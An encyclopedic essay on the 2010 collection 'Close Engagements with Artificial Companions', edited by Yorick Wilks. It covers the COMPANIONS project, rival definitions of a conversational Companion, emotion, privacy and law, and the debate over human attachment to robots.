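# "Close Engagements with Artificial Companions" (2010), edited by Yorick Wilks

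## How the book came about and what it means by a Companion

*Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* is a collection of 24 chapters about computer programs that would talk with one person for years, learn that person's habits and history, and offer both company and help. Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, edited the book, and John Benjamins published it in March 2010 as volume 8 of a series on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Wilks called such a program a Companion and the person it serves its owner. Nobody had yet built one that met his description. The 37 contributors debated how to design a Companion, whether it was a good idea, and what might happen to owners who grew fond of one.

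### Wilks and the COMPANIONS project

Wilks (1939–2023) came to computing through philosophy. Tait, Gaizauskas and Bontcheva (2023) recount in their *Obituary* that he went to Cambridge for mathematics, switched to philosophy, and studied under Margaret Masterman, who then hired him for her private laboratory for research on language and machine translation. He later built research groups at Essex, New Mexico State and Sheffield, and in 2008 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave him its lifetime achievement award. The Companion idea drew on two of his older interests, software agents and PARRY, a 1971 chatbot that imitated a paranoid patient and was one of his reasons for going to work at Stanford.

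The idea is some years older than the project that funded it. In December 2003 Wilks gave a public lecture called "Companions: Explorations in Machine Personality". King's College London's announcement, in *Digital Scholarship, Digital Culture* (2003), opens with the question of what personality a machine needs for a person who fears technology to accept it. Wilks asked the same question in nearly the same words in *Introducing artificial Companions*, his introduction to the 2010 book.

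The COMPANIONS project ran from 1 November 2006 to 31 October 2010, with 14 partners across Europe and the United States, according to the University of Oxford's *COMPANIONS* page. The University of Sheffield coordinated it. Wilks (2008), in the *Companions Project Newsletter*, put the budget at 12.88 million euros. *Virtual companions making interaction more social*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, reports that more than 10 million of funding came through the Commission's Sixth Framework Programme. The corporate partners included Loquendo, which supplied the speech recogniser and the synthetic voice; the telephone companies Telefónica and TeliaSonera; and As An Angel, a small Paris firm that made conversational characters for advertisers and banks.

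In their proposal, which CORDIS reproduces, the partners described a conversational interface to the internet for the many people whom the internet served less well than "the academics who invented it". They were thinking particularly of people living alone. They predicted that up to 40% of the population of advanced societies would live alone within 20 years, and that only half of those people would be old. The project was therefore never aimed only at the elderly, although Wilks's favourite example was an elderly person on a sofa.

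Wilks thought the project's treatment of memory was what made it original. Many owners would already have much of their lives in digital form, as images, texts and videos. By talking with the owner about this material, Wilks wrote, the Companion would give it "a narrative form, a life story", for the owner and the owner's successors. *Want an artificial pet*, a popular account of the project in the Oxford Times, also included medical records in the material.

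Putting the events of a life in order is harder than sorting an album. In *Making Information Personal*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2018) gave the example of someone who remembers marrying Lily before Susan but cannot say during which marriage his father died. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because the sequence is known for only some pairs of events. A man may be certain that all his brother's children were born between his own wedding and his wife's death without knowing which child came first. Wilks thought computers surprisingly good at this sort of reasoning. He wanted the Companion to put a whole life, in text and pictures, in a single coherent order, and he spoke of "democratising the art of autobiography".

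### From the 2007 workshop to the book

A year into the project, on 26 October 2007, the Oxford Internet Institute hosted a workshop called "Artificial Companions in Society". Wilks organised it for the e-Horizons Institute, a unit of Oxford's James Martin School of the 21st Century, and Microsoft Research supported it. Sherry Turkle, a professor of the social studies of science at MIT, opened the workshop with a public lecture, "Cyberintimacies/Cybersolitudes". One of her questions was what kinds of relationship are appropriate to have with machines.

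William Dutton, then the institute's director, attended "on the margins" and wrote about the event as it happened. In *Digital Companions*, he judged the discussion more successful than most attempts to talk across disciplines, and he credited the topic as well as the guests. Deciding what a Companion should look like, or how it should communicate, requires social scientists to think about design and computer scientists to think about social questions.

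The speakers wrote position papers, and most of those whose titles survive became chapters. David Levy's "Falling in Love with a Companion" and Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should be Slaves" kept their titles. Margaret Boden's "Conversationalists, maybe – But Confidants?" became the more neutral "Conversationalists and confidants". Wilks dropped the question mark from "A Victorian Companion?", his paper on the lady's companion as a model of manners, and Aaron Sloman changed "Digital" to "Artificial" in his title but kept the phrase "It's harder than you think". Joanie Gillispie's "Are Artificial Companions Better Than Real Ones?" is not in the book.

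Malcolm Peltu and Wilks summarised the meeting in a 2008 discussion paper, *Close engagements with artificial companions*, and the book reused its title and some of its text. Peltu repeats sentences from the description of the 2008 paper in the abstract of his afterword, *Summary and discussion of the issues*, where he also credits the workshop with giving rise to the book.

The workshop also affected the chapters' length. Boden's and the psychologist Roddy Cowie's are four pages each, and Levy still calls his six-page chapter, *Falling in love with a Companion*, a "position paper" in its abstract. Sloman's is 22 pages, and Sergei Nirenburg's, on a simulated patient, is about 24. The afterword is longer than any of them. The table follows the publisher's contents list.

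| Section | Chapters | Contributors | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Setting the scene | 2 | Turkle; Wilks | People's ties to machines; the Companion idea |
| II. Ethical and philosophical issues | 3 | Floridi; Pulman; O'Hara | What counts as a Companion; where a person ends |
| III. Social and psychological issues | 8 | Boden; Bryson; Evans; Levy; Lowe; Romano; Taylor, Jain and Swan; Wilks | Confidences, ownership, love, personality, manners |
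| IV. Design issues | 7 | Bee and colleagues; Bevacqua and colleagues; Catizone and colleagues; Cowie; Newell; Sloman; Winfield | Emotion, reminiscing over images, users' wishes, technical requirements |
| V. Special purpose Companions | 3 | Eynon and Davies; Nirenburg; Sharkey and Sharkey | Learning, a virtual patient, care of the elderly |
| VI. Afterword | 1 | Peltu and Wilks | Summary of the workshop |

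The largest group of contributors came from computing. Wilks, Stephen Pulman, Nirenburg and Roberta Catizone worked on human language. The teams around Nikolaus Bee and Elisabetta Bevacqua built on-screen characters that show emotion, and Bryson, Alan Winfield and Noel and Amanda Sharkey worked on robots. Luciano Floridi and Kieron O'Hara wrote as philosophers, as did Boden and Sloman, though both had spent decades working between philosophy and artificial intelligence. Cowie and Turkle came from psychology and social research, and Rebecca Eynon and Chris Davies wrote about education. Levy came from the computing industry and sat on the COMPANIONS project's scientific council, so he was less of an outsider than his chapter's subject might suggest.

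### Wilks's five features

Wilks gave his fullest definition just after the book appeared. Wilks (2010), in *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, a paper for a workshop in Uppsala that July, listed five distinguishing features, and he repeated them with small changes in the Gresham lecture of 2018:

1. A Companion has no central or overriding task. Its conversation never reaches a point where it is complete or has to stop, although the Companion may finish particular tasks along the way.
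2. It can sustain a conversation over a long period, ideally the owner's whole lifetime.
3. It belongs to one particular person, has a great deal of personal knowledge about that person, and serves that person's interests. In principle its memory could hold the record of that person's whole life.
4. Where it is appropriate, the Companion and its owner form a relationship of some kind, and parts of that relationship are what people would call emotional.
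5. It is not essentially an internet interface. But it needs the internet for information, including information about its owner, so one may as well treat it as a kind of internet agent.

In 2010 Wilks ended the fourth feature by adding that "shared initiative is essential", meaning that the Companion, as well as the owner, must be able to start things. He left this out in 2018. The omission matters because a program without initiative only answers when someone speaks to it. In one of his 2010 examples, a Companion might have to decide by itself to call a doctor if its owner stops responding in the middle of a conversation and is not asleep.

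Wilks meant this list to separate Companions from two kinds of existing program. The first feature rules out task-based dialogue systems, such as the flight-information systems that MIT built in the early 1990s, which let a caller ask about schedules or order a ticket by voice. The conversation has no further purpose once the caller has the ticket.

The other kind was the chatbot. ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist, had primitive "scripts" that gave it some context. PARRY had numerical parameters for fear and anger that rose and fell with the conversation, and their sum determined which reply the program picked from a stack of alternatives. Wilks described both as sets of stock responses with essentially no memory or knowledge. He still called PARRY the best conversationalist of its day, and possibly since. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial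 intelligence, had dismissed it because it did not know who the US president was. Wilks replied that most of the world's population did not know that either. His own objection was that an owner can hardly build a long relationship with something that remembers nothing either of them has said. In 2018 he made the same objection to Siri and Alexa, which he considered more sophisticated chatbots because every new input "starts them all over again".

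The definition does not quite fit some of his other remarks, or the software. Wilks himself pointed out that dogs make excellent companions and know nothing, so the knowledge in the third feature cannot be a requirement for companionship in general. The first feature proved hard to achieve. *Artificial Conversational Companions*, a later analysis of what such agents require, observes that most of the prototypes did have a central task, such as discussing photos or the owner's day at work, because the language technology of the time could handle only restricted subjects.

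### Other contributors' definitions

Pulman began from the ordinary word. In the abstract of *Conditions for Companionhood* (2010) he promises conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for anything, "virtual or real", to count as a companion in the everyday sense. The conditions themselves are known from Masthoff, in her 2011 review of *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, who lists five. A companion must

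- have intentions towards its owner,
- recognise its owner as an individual,
- behave predictably,
- be able to predict its owner's behaviour, and
- be independent.

Conversation is not on the list. Masthoff reports that Pulman concluded it was unnecessary, even though he was a computational linguist who worked on one of the project's talking prototypes. A dog would seem to pass his test, or come close. PARRY would fail because it could not tell one person from another. It is less clear whether a Companion of Wilks's kind would pass. Recognising its owner would be relatively easy, but philosophers disagree about whether a program can have intentions towards anyone, and independence is in tension with Wilks's demand that a Companion serve its owner's interests. Masthoff found the conditions a sensible start but vague. She asked how much of an owner's behaviour the machine must predict, given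 that people often fail to predict what their own partners will do. She also thought the list should include some ability to communicate, to distinguish companions from other adaptive systems.

Pulman held that a companion needs a consistent personality, which fits his condition of predictability. Wilks accepted this for human beings but saw no reason to expect it of a machine, and he suggested an "agency" of several personalities that would share the same knowledge of the owner. He borrowed an example from Will Lowe, another contributor, of an owner who might want a harsh Companion in the gym and, presumably, a gentler one at home.

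In his own chapter, Lowe asks the more basic question of whether a Companion is another being at all or an extension of its owner. He called the choice tactical, because we can think of Companions, program them and regulate them either as others or as parts of ourselves, and one approach will work better. In Masthoff's account, Lowe wonders whether Companions might be cooler-headed versions of their owners, and he discusses owners who choose a Companion to match their religion or worldview. If he is right, much of the argument about relationships with machines rests on an undefended assumption that the owner and the Companion are two separate parties, since a cooler-headed version of oneself is not obviously someone else.

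O'Hara (2010), in *Arius in Cyberspace*, set aside the usual English meaning of "companion". He defined a companion as an agent whose purpose derives from the intentions of an individual human being, and which contains a great deal of knowledge about that individual, obtained from the individual. Company and affection hardly enter into this definition. He called the person the "original", where Wilks would have said "owner". The companion represents its original in dealings with banks, government offices and websites. The original cannot give it detailed instructions, because people who could manage the details would not need a companion. It therefore has to act on what it knows about the person, much of which nobody else could supply. O'Hara argued that such agents, if they became common, would unsettle the line between what is inside a person and what is outside.

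The contributors also disagreed about whether Companions could have a physical form. Wilks, in the Oxford Internet Institute's description of *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, defined them as software agents and "not robots". Yet Bryson has robots in her title, Dylan Evans wrote about intimate relationships between humans and robots, and the Sharkeys wrote about robots that look after old people. Turkle's title includes the phrase "on the threshold of robotic Companions". The discussion paper of 2008 had allowed for both software and robots. The afterword, which Wilks co-wrote, counted the Roomba vacuum cleaner as a companion. This surprised Masthoff, who owned one and complained that the volume never settled what the term covers. Benyon and Mival, who were members of the project, also took a broad view. In *Scenarios for Companions*, they thought that a home full of hidden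 sensors and computing could be a Companion.

Some of this is only a difference of emphasis. Wilks cared about talk and knowledge, and thought it less important whether the Companion was housed in a phone, a toy or the furry handbag he liked to imagine on the sofa. A chapter about a robot that chats could fit his scheme with little change. Sloman's objection is harder to accommodate. In the abstract of *Requirements for Artificial Companions* (2010), he argues that a Companion without arbitrary restrictions would have to solve many problems beyond the artificial intelligence of the time, including some that arise in designing robots for practical work around the house. Even a Companion that only talks would face these problems, because it needs some understanding of spoons, floors and mugs to advise an owner on getting spilled porridge off the floor, or to interpret a phrase like "the mug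 I used yesterday". Sloman did not think anyone yet knew how to give it that understanding.

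## Wilks's Victorian Companion and the objections to it

In the example Wilks used most often, an old person sits on a sofa beside a soft toy or a large furry handbag, which chats for much of the day. In the Gresham lecture, Wilks said it would also deal with letters from the council and demands from utility companies, arrange nurses' visits, keep track of pills, order food, and remind its owner of the plots of television serials. He called this version the Senior Companion, and had in mind people who cannot manage the small buttons on phones and remote controls. For children he imagined a Junior Companion, a backpack that would be hard to take off, would see the child safely across roads, and might speak elementary French on the way to school.

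Wilks liked that the handbag had no face, though he admitted that this might be a minority taste. He pointed out that a Companion could take over a nearby screen if it had something to show. He thought an abstract figure might be better than a human face whose lips did not quite match its words, and the COMPANIONS project chose a logo without a mouth for that reason.

Wilks based the handbag's behaviour on the paid companion of a Victorian lady. In Uppsala he called this a "semi-serious proposal" and listed 14 traits "in no scientific manner". The ideal companion is polite, discreet, modest and trustworthy. She knows her place, depends on her employer and keeps her emotions firmly under control. She is also witty, cheerful, well informed and diverting. Her looks do not matter, she stays for the long term if possible, and she may socialise a little with other companions when off duty.

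Wilks did not hold to every item. Politeness heads the list, yet in the same paper he cited research by Cheepen and Monaghan, who found that excessive thanks from cash machines repelled customers, because they knew a machine could not mean it. In *On being a Victorian Companion*, his chapter in the 2010 book, Wilks doubted that owners would always want a polite or agreeable Companion. Cheerfulness also appears in the afterword's list of features, but Masthoff was not sure she could cope with a companion that was always cheerful. It seems best to read the 14 traits as a default that an owner could change.

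The historical job was also less pleasant than the list suggests. In 2018 Wilks noted that the novelist Fanny Burney called such a woman a "toad-eater", slang for a poor relation who had to put up with a rich family's insults and practical jokes. He still said he would find it hard to abuse a computer with these 14 traits, although the toad-eater presumably had most of them and her employers abused her.

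### Emotion in words and emotion on a face

The contributors disagreed most about the companion's restraint. Wilks complained that many research Companions constantly pressed their emotions on people, which he thought might be a mistake. He believed that language carries emotion more subtly than a face does, since it can disguise a feeling as well as reveal it. Addressing someone by first name or as "Sir" can please or offend, and people speaking a foreign language often offend without knowing it. He argued in his chapter's abstract that researchers who build on-screen characters underrate language as a trigger for emotion.

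He also doubted that programs could detect what an owner was feeling. Many relied on the emotional value of single words, so they would mark "cancer" as negative and misread "I have found a cure for cancer". Chatbots had congratulated people on the death of relatives. More elaborate systems depended on examples labelled by hand, but annotators vary much more over whether a remark expresses fear than over whether a word names a company. One theory treated emotion as a response to the success or failure of plans, but people who are just chatting often have no plan.

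Wilks did want a Companion to respond to its owner's mood. He described a scheme by Worgan and Moore that places the owner and the Companion on a two-dimensional map of emotion. The Companion can then stay close to the owner's mood or try to draw the owner towards a happier one. Wilks thought the owner should decide, and that an ideal Companion would ask whether the owner wanted cheering up or would "rather stay miserable".

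Bee, André and colleagues (2010), in *The use of affective and attentive cues in an empathic computer-based companion*, give the face a much larger role, although their character, Alfred, is also a servant, a virtual butler. Alfred's software analyses the sound of a person's voice, tracks their eyes and responds with facial expressions and glances. The chapter distinguishes three kinds of empathy. In parallel empathy, Alfred copies the person's emotion. In reactive empathy, he responds with a suitable emotion of his own, such as pity when the person is gloomy. In deliberate empathy, he tries to change how the person feels, for example by reminding a nervous student how well she has prepared.

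The software copies an emotion by turning the sound of the person's voice into three values, for pleasure, arousal and dominance, and using the same values to set Alfred's facial expression. It uses rules to react to an emotion. One rule classifies a display of distress as a bad event for someone Alfred likes, and the emotional model then produces "sorry for". Deliberate empathy needed further work because the program usually needs information about why the person is upset.

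Recognising the emotion was already difficult. On recordings of actors, the software identified the correct emotion out of seven 83% of the time. With four emotions, its accuracy was 57% on the spontaneous speech of children talking to a robot dog. It was 41% on recordings that students made themselves, when the software had not been trained on the speaker; random guessing would score about 25%. A Companion could be trained on its owner's voice, but even with such training the students' results ranged from 24% to 74%. Mistakes could also be unpleasant. Bee and colleagues warned that a sad person may take a smile for gloating.

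*GRETA*, by Bevacqua, Prepin and colleagues, is about listening. Greta is a three-dimensional character who nods, smiles, frowns or raises her eyebrows while a person talks. A camera and a microphone pick up events such as a nod or a change of pitch, and each event has a certain probability of triggering a response. Greta responds less often if the person's gaze and posture suggest they are losing interest. The team gave the system different personalities, including the outgoing Poppy, who smiles and nods, and the argumentative Spike, who mostly frowns. They also connected the system to Sony's robot dog AIBO, which wags its tail where Greta would smile.

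Greta can nod along to a story without understanding it. When the system has no information about what she "believes" of the speaker's words, it falls back on signals such as nods and raised eyebrows. Human listeners do this too, but Wilks wanted a well-informed companion, and Greta could respond without being one. The researchers still specified Greta's own speeches by hand.

In *Look, emotion, language and behavior in a believable virtual Companion*, Romano moved furthest from the Victorian model. She described a good friend as someone who makes you laugh, shares your deepest emotions and listens when you need it, and asked whether a synthetic character could have these qualities. She provisionally gave the character the status of a person. Masthoff reports that Boden did not believe Companions would be capable of real empathy. That objection applies less to Wilks's proposal, because an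 employer does not expect a paid companion to share her deepest emotions.

None of these chapters settles what owners would prefer. Wilks himself praised Paro, a furry robot seal that wriggles when held and has no language, and he accepted that dog owners enjoy open displays of affection.

### Boden, Wilks and Tommy

In *Conversationalists and confidants* (2010), Boden allowed that machines might make conversation but objected to them as confidants, a role that a lady's companion fills. Wilks quoted her argument at length in Uppsala. Boden wrote that most secrets are kept from only some people. An owner could tell a Companion not to repeat something to Tommy, but a human confidant usually needs no such instruction, because it is obvious that the news would upset Tommy, or that the owner would be upset if Tommy knew. She asked how a Companion could recognize this. The owner could forbid it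 to tell anyone, including other Companions, but might not always remember to. Family feuds add to the difficulty. Some family websites had a function for such cases that kept Robbie from ever seeing what Billie posted, and Boden wondered whether Companions could have something similar or more subtle.

Wilks replied that explicit secrets are easy for a machine to keep. "Never tell this to Tommy" is a stored fact with a restriction attached, and a machine will remember the restriction better than a person would. He also suspected that Boden overrated human tact, since he thought most people have to be told whom they may tell. He thought the problem would seldom arise anyway, because a Companion would normally talk only to its owner and could keep its replies short when phoning a friend or a restaurant.

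This protects the secrets that an owner marks, but Boden was worried about the ones nobody thinks to mark. Suppose an owner mentions a hospital appointment on Thursday and doesn't ask the Companion to keep it quiet. Tommy then rings to suggest lunch that day. A helpful and truthful answer would reveal the appointment, and no stored restriction would prevent it. Even if she had marked her diagnosis as secret, the Companion would have to work out that the appointment hints at it. A designer could have the Companion tell nobody anything without permission, but then the owner would have to keep granting permissions, and a Companion that needed one for every phone call would be much less useful to an old person.

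It is also not clear that Companions would deal with only one person. Wilks's last trait allows them to socialise, and he expected them in time to gossip behind their owners' backs. His chapter describes communication between Companions as important and helpful to users. His point about human tact is stronger. People do blurt things out, and a Companion might only need to be as careful as a reasonably careful friend. But Boden's objection still stands, because Wilks gave no evidence of how often people need to be told that something is secret, and he did not explain how a program would meet even that standard when nobody had told it.

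### The law, the police and the owner's death

A Companion's discretion doesn't protect its owner if someone else can open its memory. Wilks expected businesses, security services, governments and researchers to want access, perhaps to all the Companions in a society. He thought a law giving people ownership of their personal data, with rights over its sale and distribution, would automatically cover what a Companion had learned, but he noted that most countries had no such law in 2010.

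Ownership might not have helped as much as Wilks hoped. It does not stop a court from ordering a search, and owners can sign their rights away to a manufacturer in exchange for a service. Wilks saw part of this problem, writing that the police would find a murder suspect's Companion very useful and that courts might have to decide whether talking to it counted as self-incrimination. Some owners might want the same protection as for conversations with a priest, a doctor or a spouse, whom common-law courts cannot always force to testify. He left these questions unanswered and turned to what he considered a more realistic case, an owner who wants to keep something from the children. In *What Will A Companionable Internet Agent Be Like?*, an Oxford lecture three days before the Uppsala workshop, Wilks (2010) again asked whether a government or the manufacturer would demand access.

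A Companion that books tables and pays bills can also do damage. In his chapter, Wilks compared Companions to dogs, which he argued English common law already treats as beings that are not human but are to some degree responsible for their actions, and whose characters people can assess. The comparison is attractive because a court could deal with a Companion's behaviour without first deciding whether it was a person. It is less helpful for deciding who should pay for the damage. Someone bitten by a dog can seek compensation from its owner, but a Companion's character would come partly from its manufacturer and partly from years of conversation with its owner, and the law on dogs offers little guidance on dividing the blame between them.

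Wilks also expected new laws on the ownership, inheritance and destruction of Companions. An owner might say that the children must never hear of some episode, "even when I am gone", and the Companion would then have to decide what to tell each relative. He imagined it holding power of attorney if its owner became incapable and, with the owner's advance permission, comforting the family in conversation after the owner's death. In his chapter he suggested that many owners might want a Companion to grow more like them in voice, face, personality and memories until it became a "self-avatar", with unforeseen consequences after the owner's death. Such a Companion would barely resemble the Victorian lady's companion, who was a separate person from her employer.

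### O'Hara on where the person ends

In his chapter, O'Hara too imagined companions that outlive the people they represent. Great-grandchildren could question one about an ancestor they barely remembered. Lawyers could consult it over a disputed will, and a doctor could ask it whether an apparently brain-dead patient would have wanted life support switched off. O'Hara admitted that it is difficult to say what a dead relative would have liked, but he thought a machine could still be reliable if it had a good enough model of the person and the question was narrow enough.

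Following the philosopher Andy Clark, Wilks begins by arguing that people already do some of their thinking outside their heads, using surroundings they have arranged to help them, from written symbols to institutions. The theft of a laptop with several years' work on it therefore feels more like an attack on the person than the theft of more valuable jewellery.

A laptop does not act by itself, however. O'Hara explained the difference using Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that a written text cannot explain or defend itself, and "doesn't know to whom it should speak and to whom it should not". The last complaint is very close to Boden's about Tommy, but O'Hara was more hopeful. He thought software was overcoming all three weaknesses, partly by attaching permissions to information, which is also Wilks's solution and has the same gap. But if a companion can choose its audience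 and act without direct commands, it is no longer just a notebook.

"Arius in Cyberspace" takes its title from a Berber priest who died in AD 336. Arius tried to make sense of the Christian Trinity by treating Father, Son and Holy Spirit as separate, with the Son a created being and possibly an inferior one. The Church condemned this as heresy and settled on three persons in one God. O'Hara's new trinity consists of a human body, its virtual avatar and the furry handbag, and he rejected both ancient solutions for this trinity. The companion acts too independently to be the same as its original or merely a tool, but its purposes and much of its knowledge come from the original, so it is not a separate person either. He compared it with Boswell's portrait of Samuel Johnson. Johnson supplied much of the material and had considerable editorial control, but Boswell determined the final portrait,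 which Johnson would not have endorsed.

To decide when a companion may speak for someone, O'Hara proposed testing the "fit" between the companion's model of that person and the actual person. He considered the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human, irrelevant because nobody needs a companion to hide what it is. A companion with a better fit may legitimately act in more situations, just as a solicitor can represent a client only if the client has briefed him well. The more widely the companion acts, the more it becomes part of who the person is.

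O'Hara recognised that a model of someone's personality is difficult to check because personality is not fixed. He borrowed the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's example of a shy man who is aggressive online. The aggression may be his true character, or a fantasy that saves him from facing his weakness, and a companion that modelled him would have to choose between these interpretations. O'Hara also suggested that companions might correct memories they found to be false, which would make them more accurate about the past but a poorer match for the person who remembers it. His test works best for practical matters, such as the price someone will pay for a sofa, and becomes uncertain for wills and life support, where a mistake would matter most.

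### What the engineers could build

O'Hara assumed for the sake of argument that the research would succeed. Sloman thought the task was harder than most people realised, as his examples of the spilled porridge and yesterday's mug suggest. In *Requirements for Artificial Companions* he added that some owners will need advice on which devices to buy and how to use them, and that giving it requires the same ability to see, reason and plan that a household robot needs. According to Masthoff, Sloman distinguished Companions that entertain from Companions that help, and considered the helpful ones harder to build.

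Wilks's handbag was supposed to do both, but his methods suited entertainment better. If the owner mentions Paris, the Companion can look the city up on Wikipedia and ask whether she saw the Eiffel Tower. Wilks openly called the result a "plausible illusion of general knowledge". That may be enough for a chat about a holiday, but not for explaining how to open a pill bottle. By 2018 he was discussing the problem himself, using the example that you can push your fingers into water but not into a table. He noted that much of this knowledge lies below the level of straightforward rules, but he thought the question was still open because of progress in machine learning.

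The prototypes were more modest than the handbag. The Senior Companion demonstration looked up its user's friends on Facebook, independently of any conversation. *How was your day?*, by Cavazza, Santos de la Cámara and colleagues, describes another prototype, which let people talk freely about their day at the office, interrupt the on-screen character and correct it. Emotion affected the dialogue, so the project was building the kind of displayed feeling that its director had reservations about. Benyon and Mival's examples included a Health and Fitness Companion. O'Hara mentions trials with Nabaztag, a plastic rabbit connected to the internet, and with an animated version of the comedian Ken Dodd, which disconcertingly lacked his Liverpool accent.

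Wilks defended his list of traits as "a priori thoughts", and asked what else anyone could have at that stage of the technology. Newell suggested an answer in the subtitle of his chapter, *Artificial Companions in society: Consulting the users*. He argued that before building a Companion, designers must consider which facilities it should and should not provide, what its likely users need and want, and how it would affect them and society. Masthoff called the chapter "much needed", because most of the others described designs without mentioning what users thought.

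Benyon and Mival held two focus groups of ten to twelve people, aged 64 to 93, at a retirement and day care centre in Livingston, Scotland, with an AIBO walking about the room. They found that participants hardly commented on its endearing movements but wanted to know what it could do for them. Participants agreed that they would like a robot servant to make the tea and do the ironing. They rejected artificial companions outright at first, but warmed noticeably to the idea when the researchers suggested one that played games.

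One participant, Andrew, returned to play chess with AIBO in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden researcher typed AIBO's words. AIBO told a joke, walked across the board and announced that it was going to beat him. Andrew talked to it throughout, and said that when it took the initiative it felt like "a bit more than a lump of plastic". This supports Wilks's demand for shared initiative, though it comes from one man in one session, with a human supplying AIBO's side of the conversation. Benyon and Mival later ran Wizard of Oz studies with more than forty people using PhotoPal, a Companion for photographs. The method let them study how people respond to a Companion before anyone could build one, but it could not show whether software could sustain the conversation.

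## The dispute over loving, owning and being cared for by machines

The contributors who argued about attachment had no Companions to study, so they drew on toys, above all the Tamagotchi, a plastic egg with a tiny screen that became a craze in 1997. Its owner pressed buttons to feed, clean and amuse a creature on the screen, which died if neglected. In his Gresham lecture, Wilks recalled sensible people rushing home so that theirs would not "pine", and he found it extraordinary that they felt guilty about a cheap toy that could not even speak. Masthoff picked out odder examples from the book, of people who refused to board a plane because their Tamagotchi would die and people who gave up their bed to a doll. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, wrote that Tamagotchis, like radios and children, had distracted drivers and led to fatal accidents. She also remembered working in the 1990s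 on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it.

Most of this is anecdotal, and Masthoff said the same of the book's quotations from users. People who felt nothing for their Tamagotchi had no story to tell, so these examples don't show how common the guilt was. The toys show at most how easily an attachment can start, because the craze was brief and Wilks wanted a Companion to last a lifetime.

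### Turkle on authenticity

Turkle had done more systematic work than the others. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she described a decade of fieldwork with toys and robots. In one study, 30 schoolchildren took home a Furby, a furry robot that first speaks its own language and gradually switches to English. Most of the children became convinced they had taught it to speak. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

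Old people in Massachusetts nursing homes reacted just as strongly. Andy, 74, said his robot baby doll resembled his ex-wife, and he liked seeing its face when he woke up. Jonathan, also 74, wished his doll were cleverer, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot that "wouldn't criticize me". Ruth, 72, whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that Paro, the robot seal, was depressed too. She stroked it and told it life was hard, and Turkle thought this was a way of comforting herself.

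In 2001, Turkle and her colleagues tested whether explaining a robot to children would change how they treated it. They introduced 30 children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT with a broken arm. The children wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked eyes and imitated movements, ending with its instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention. The study was small, and adults might behave differently, but it suggests that people can understand a machine and still treat it as a playmate.

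Turkle argued that such machines push our "Darwinian buttons". Humans evolved in a world where anything that made eye contact and followed them around was alive, so they never needed to distinguish real relationships from simulated ones. Machines that ask for care are particularly effective at this. A robot doll cries until someone picks it up, whereas a child has to imagine what a teddy bear wants.

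Turkle worried that relationships with robots are not authentic, because only one party can feel anything. When a person refuses to return our affection, we are disappointed about something that was possible, but a robot's owner supplies both halves of the relationship. Turkle feared that people would stop minding the difference. At a Darwin exhibition in New York, her 14-year-old daughter looked at a motionless Galapagos turtle and remarked that the museum could have used a robot. Several other children agreed, and saw no need to tell visitors it wasn't real. This is weak evidence about love, since a turtle asleep in a cage offers visitors very little to value. But Turkle was asking more broadly what kind of people we become if we no longer care whether anyone is there, and surveying satisfied owners would not settle that question.

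### Levy's prediction and Evans's two robots

In her chapter of the 2010 book, Turkle observed that most of the other contributors saw only technical obstacles to robot Companions. Levy was among the most confident. He took his example from Turkle's 1984 book, *The Second Self*, which describes an MIT hacker she called Anthony, who had "tried out" having girlfriends but preferred to relate to computers. Levy argued in the abstract of *Falling in love with a Companion* that artificial intelligence had since advanced so far that "significant numbers" of Anthonys and their female counterparts would fall in love with software Companions in the foreseeable future. According to Masthoff, Levy considered this completely normal.

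One hacker is weak evidence for a forecast, but Levy had made a longer case in his book *Love and Sex with Robots*. As Sullins (2010) notes in a review, the book starts from ten factors in human attraction. Levy reasoned that if engineers can build machines that reproduce enough of these factors, people will respond to the machines much as they respond to one another. This claim is about human feelings, so it could be true even if the machines felt nothing.

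Several sceptics accepted that people would grow attached to machines. The philosopher Troy Jollimore, in *This Endless Space* (2015), an essay on the film *Her*, thought Levy "quite possibly correct" that many people would develop friendship and even romantic love for computers. Wilks also found Levy persuasive on people's affection for machines, but replied that this fact about human psychology did not settle what a Companion should express. He could therefore still prefer Companions to be emotionally restrained.

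Dylan Evans attacked a different claim of Levy's, that a relationship with a robot could be better than one with a human being. In the abstract of his chapter, Evans, in *Wanting the impossible*, separates Levy's conclusion from his main reason for it:

- The "greater satisfaction thesis" is the conclusion that people might find relationships with robot Companions more satisfying than relationships with humans.
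- The "total specification argument" is the reason. People will be able to specify the features of a robot Companion precisely in accordance with their wishes, which nobody can do with a human partner.

The argument is plausible for eye colour or a taste in music, but Evans says it fails for some of the behaviour people want from a partner. He illustrates this with two imaginary robots, the FREEBOT, which can permanently reject its owner, and the RELIABOT, which cannot.

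A RELIABOT will never leave its owner, but the owner can't take its loyalty as a compliment, because it would have stayed with anyone who bought it. An owner who wants a partner to stay by choice has to order a FREEBOT, which may leave. People want a partner who is free to leave, but they also want to be sure that the partner won't, and no manufacturer can supply both. This seems to be what Evans means in his subtitle by "the dilemma at the heart of intimate human–robot relationships".

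So Evans rejects the premise that owners can get everything they wish for by specifying it. He can still accept that engineers could build either robot and that people would fall in love with one. His objection removes the main support that Levy gave for the greater satisfaction thesis, but it does not refute the thesis, because robots might be more satisfying for some other reason.

Levy's book gives part of an answer, in a passage quoted by *Till Malfunction Do Us Part*, a hostile review in The New Atlantis. He suggested that designers could program imperfections into a robot and let its owner adjust a "friction" setting. This doesn't meet the objection, since a partner that argues only because its owner turned up the setting is still a RELIABOT.

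Levy's better reply is that his thesis is comparative. Human partners are free, but they come with no guarantee of staying, and many leave. An owner who settles for a RELIABOT gives up a partner's freedom but might gain enough in other ways to come out ahead. Some people may not miss that freedom. One graduate student told Turkle that she would exchange her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it produced "caring behavior", and that she would happily supply the illusion of company herself. Levy's forecast in the 2010 book only needs a significant number of people like her, but the greater satisfaction thesis would then apply to some owners, not to relationships in general.

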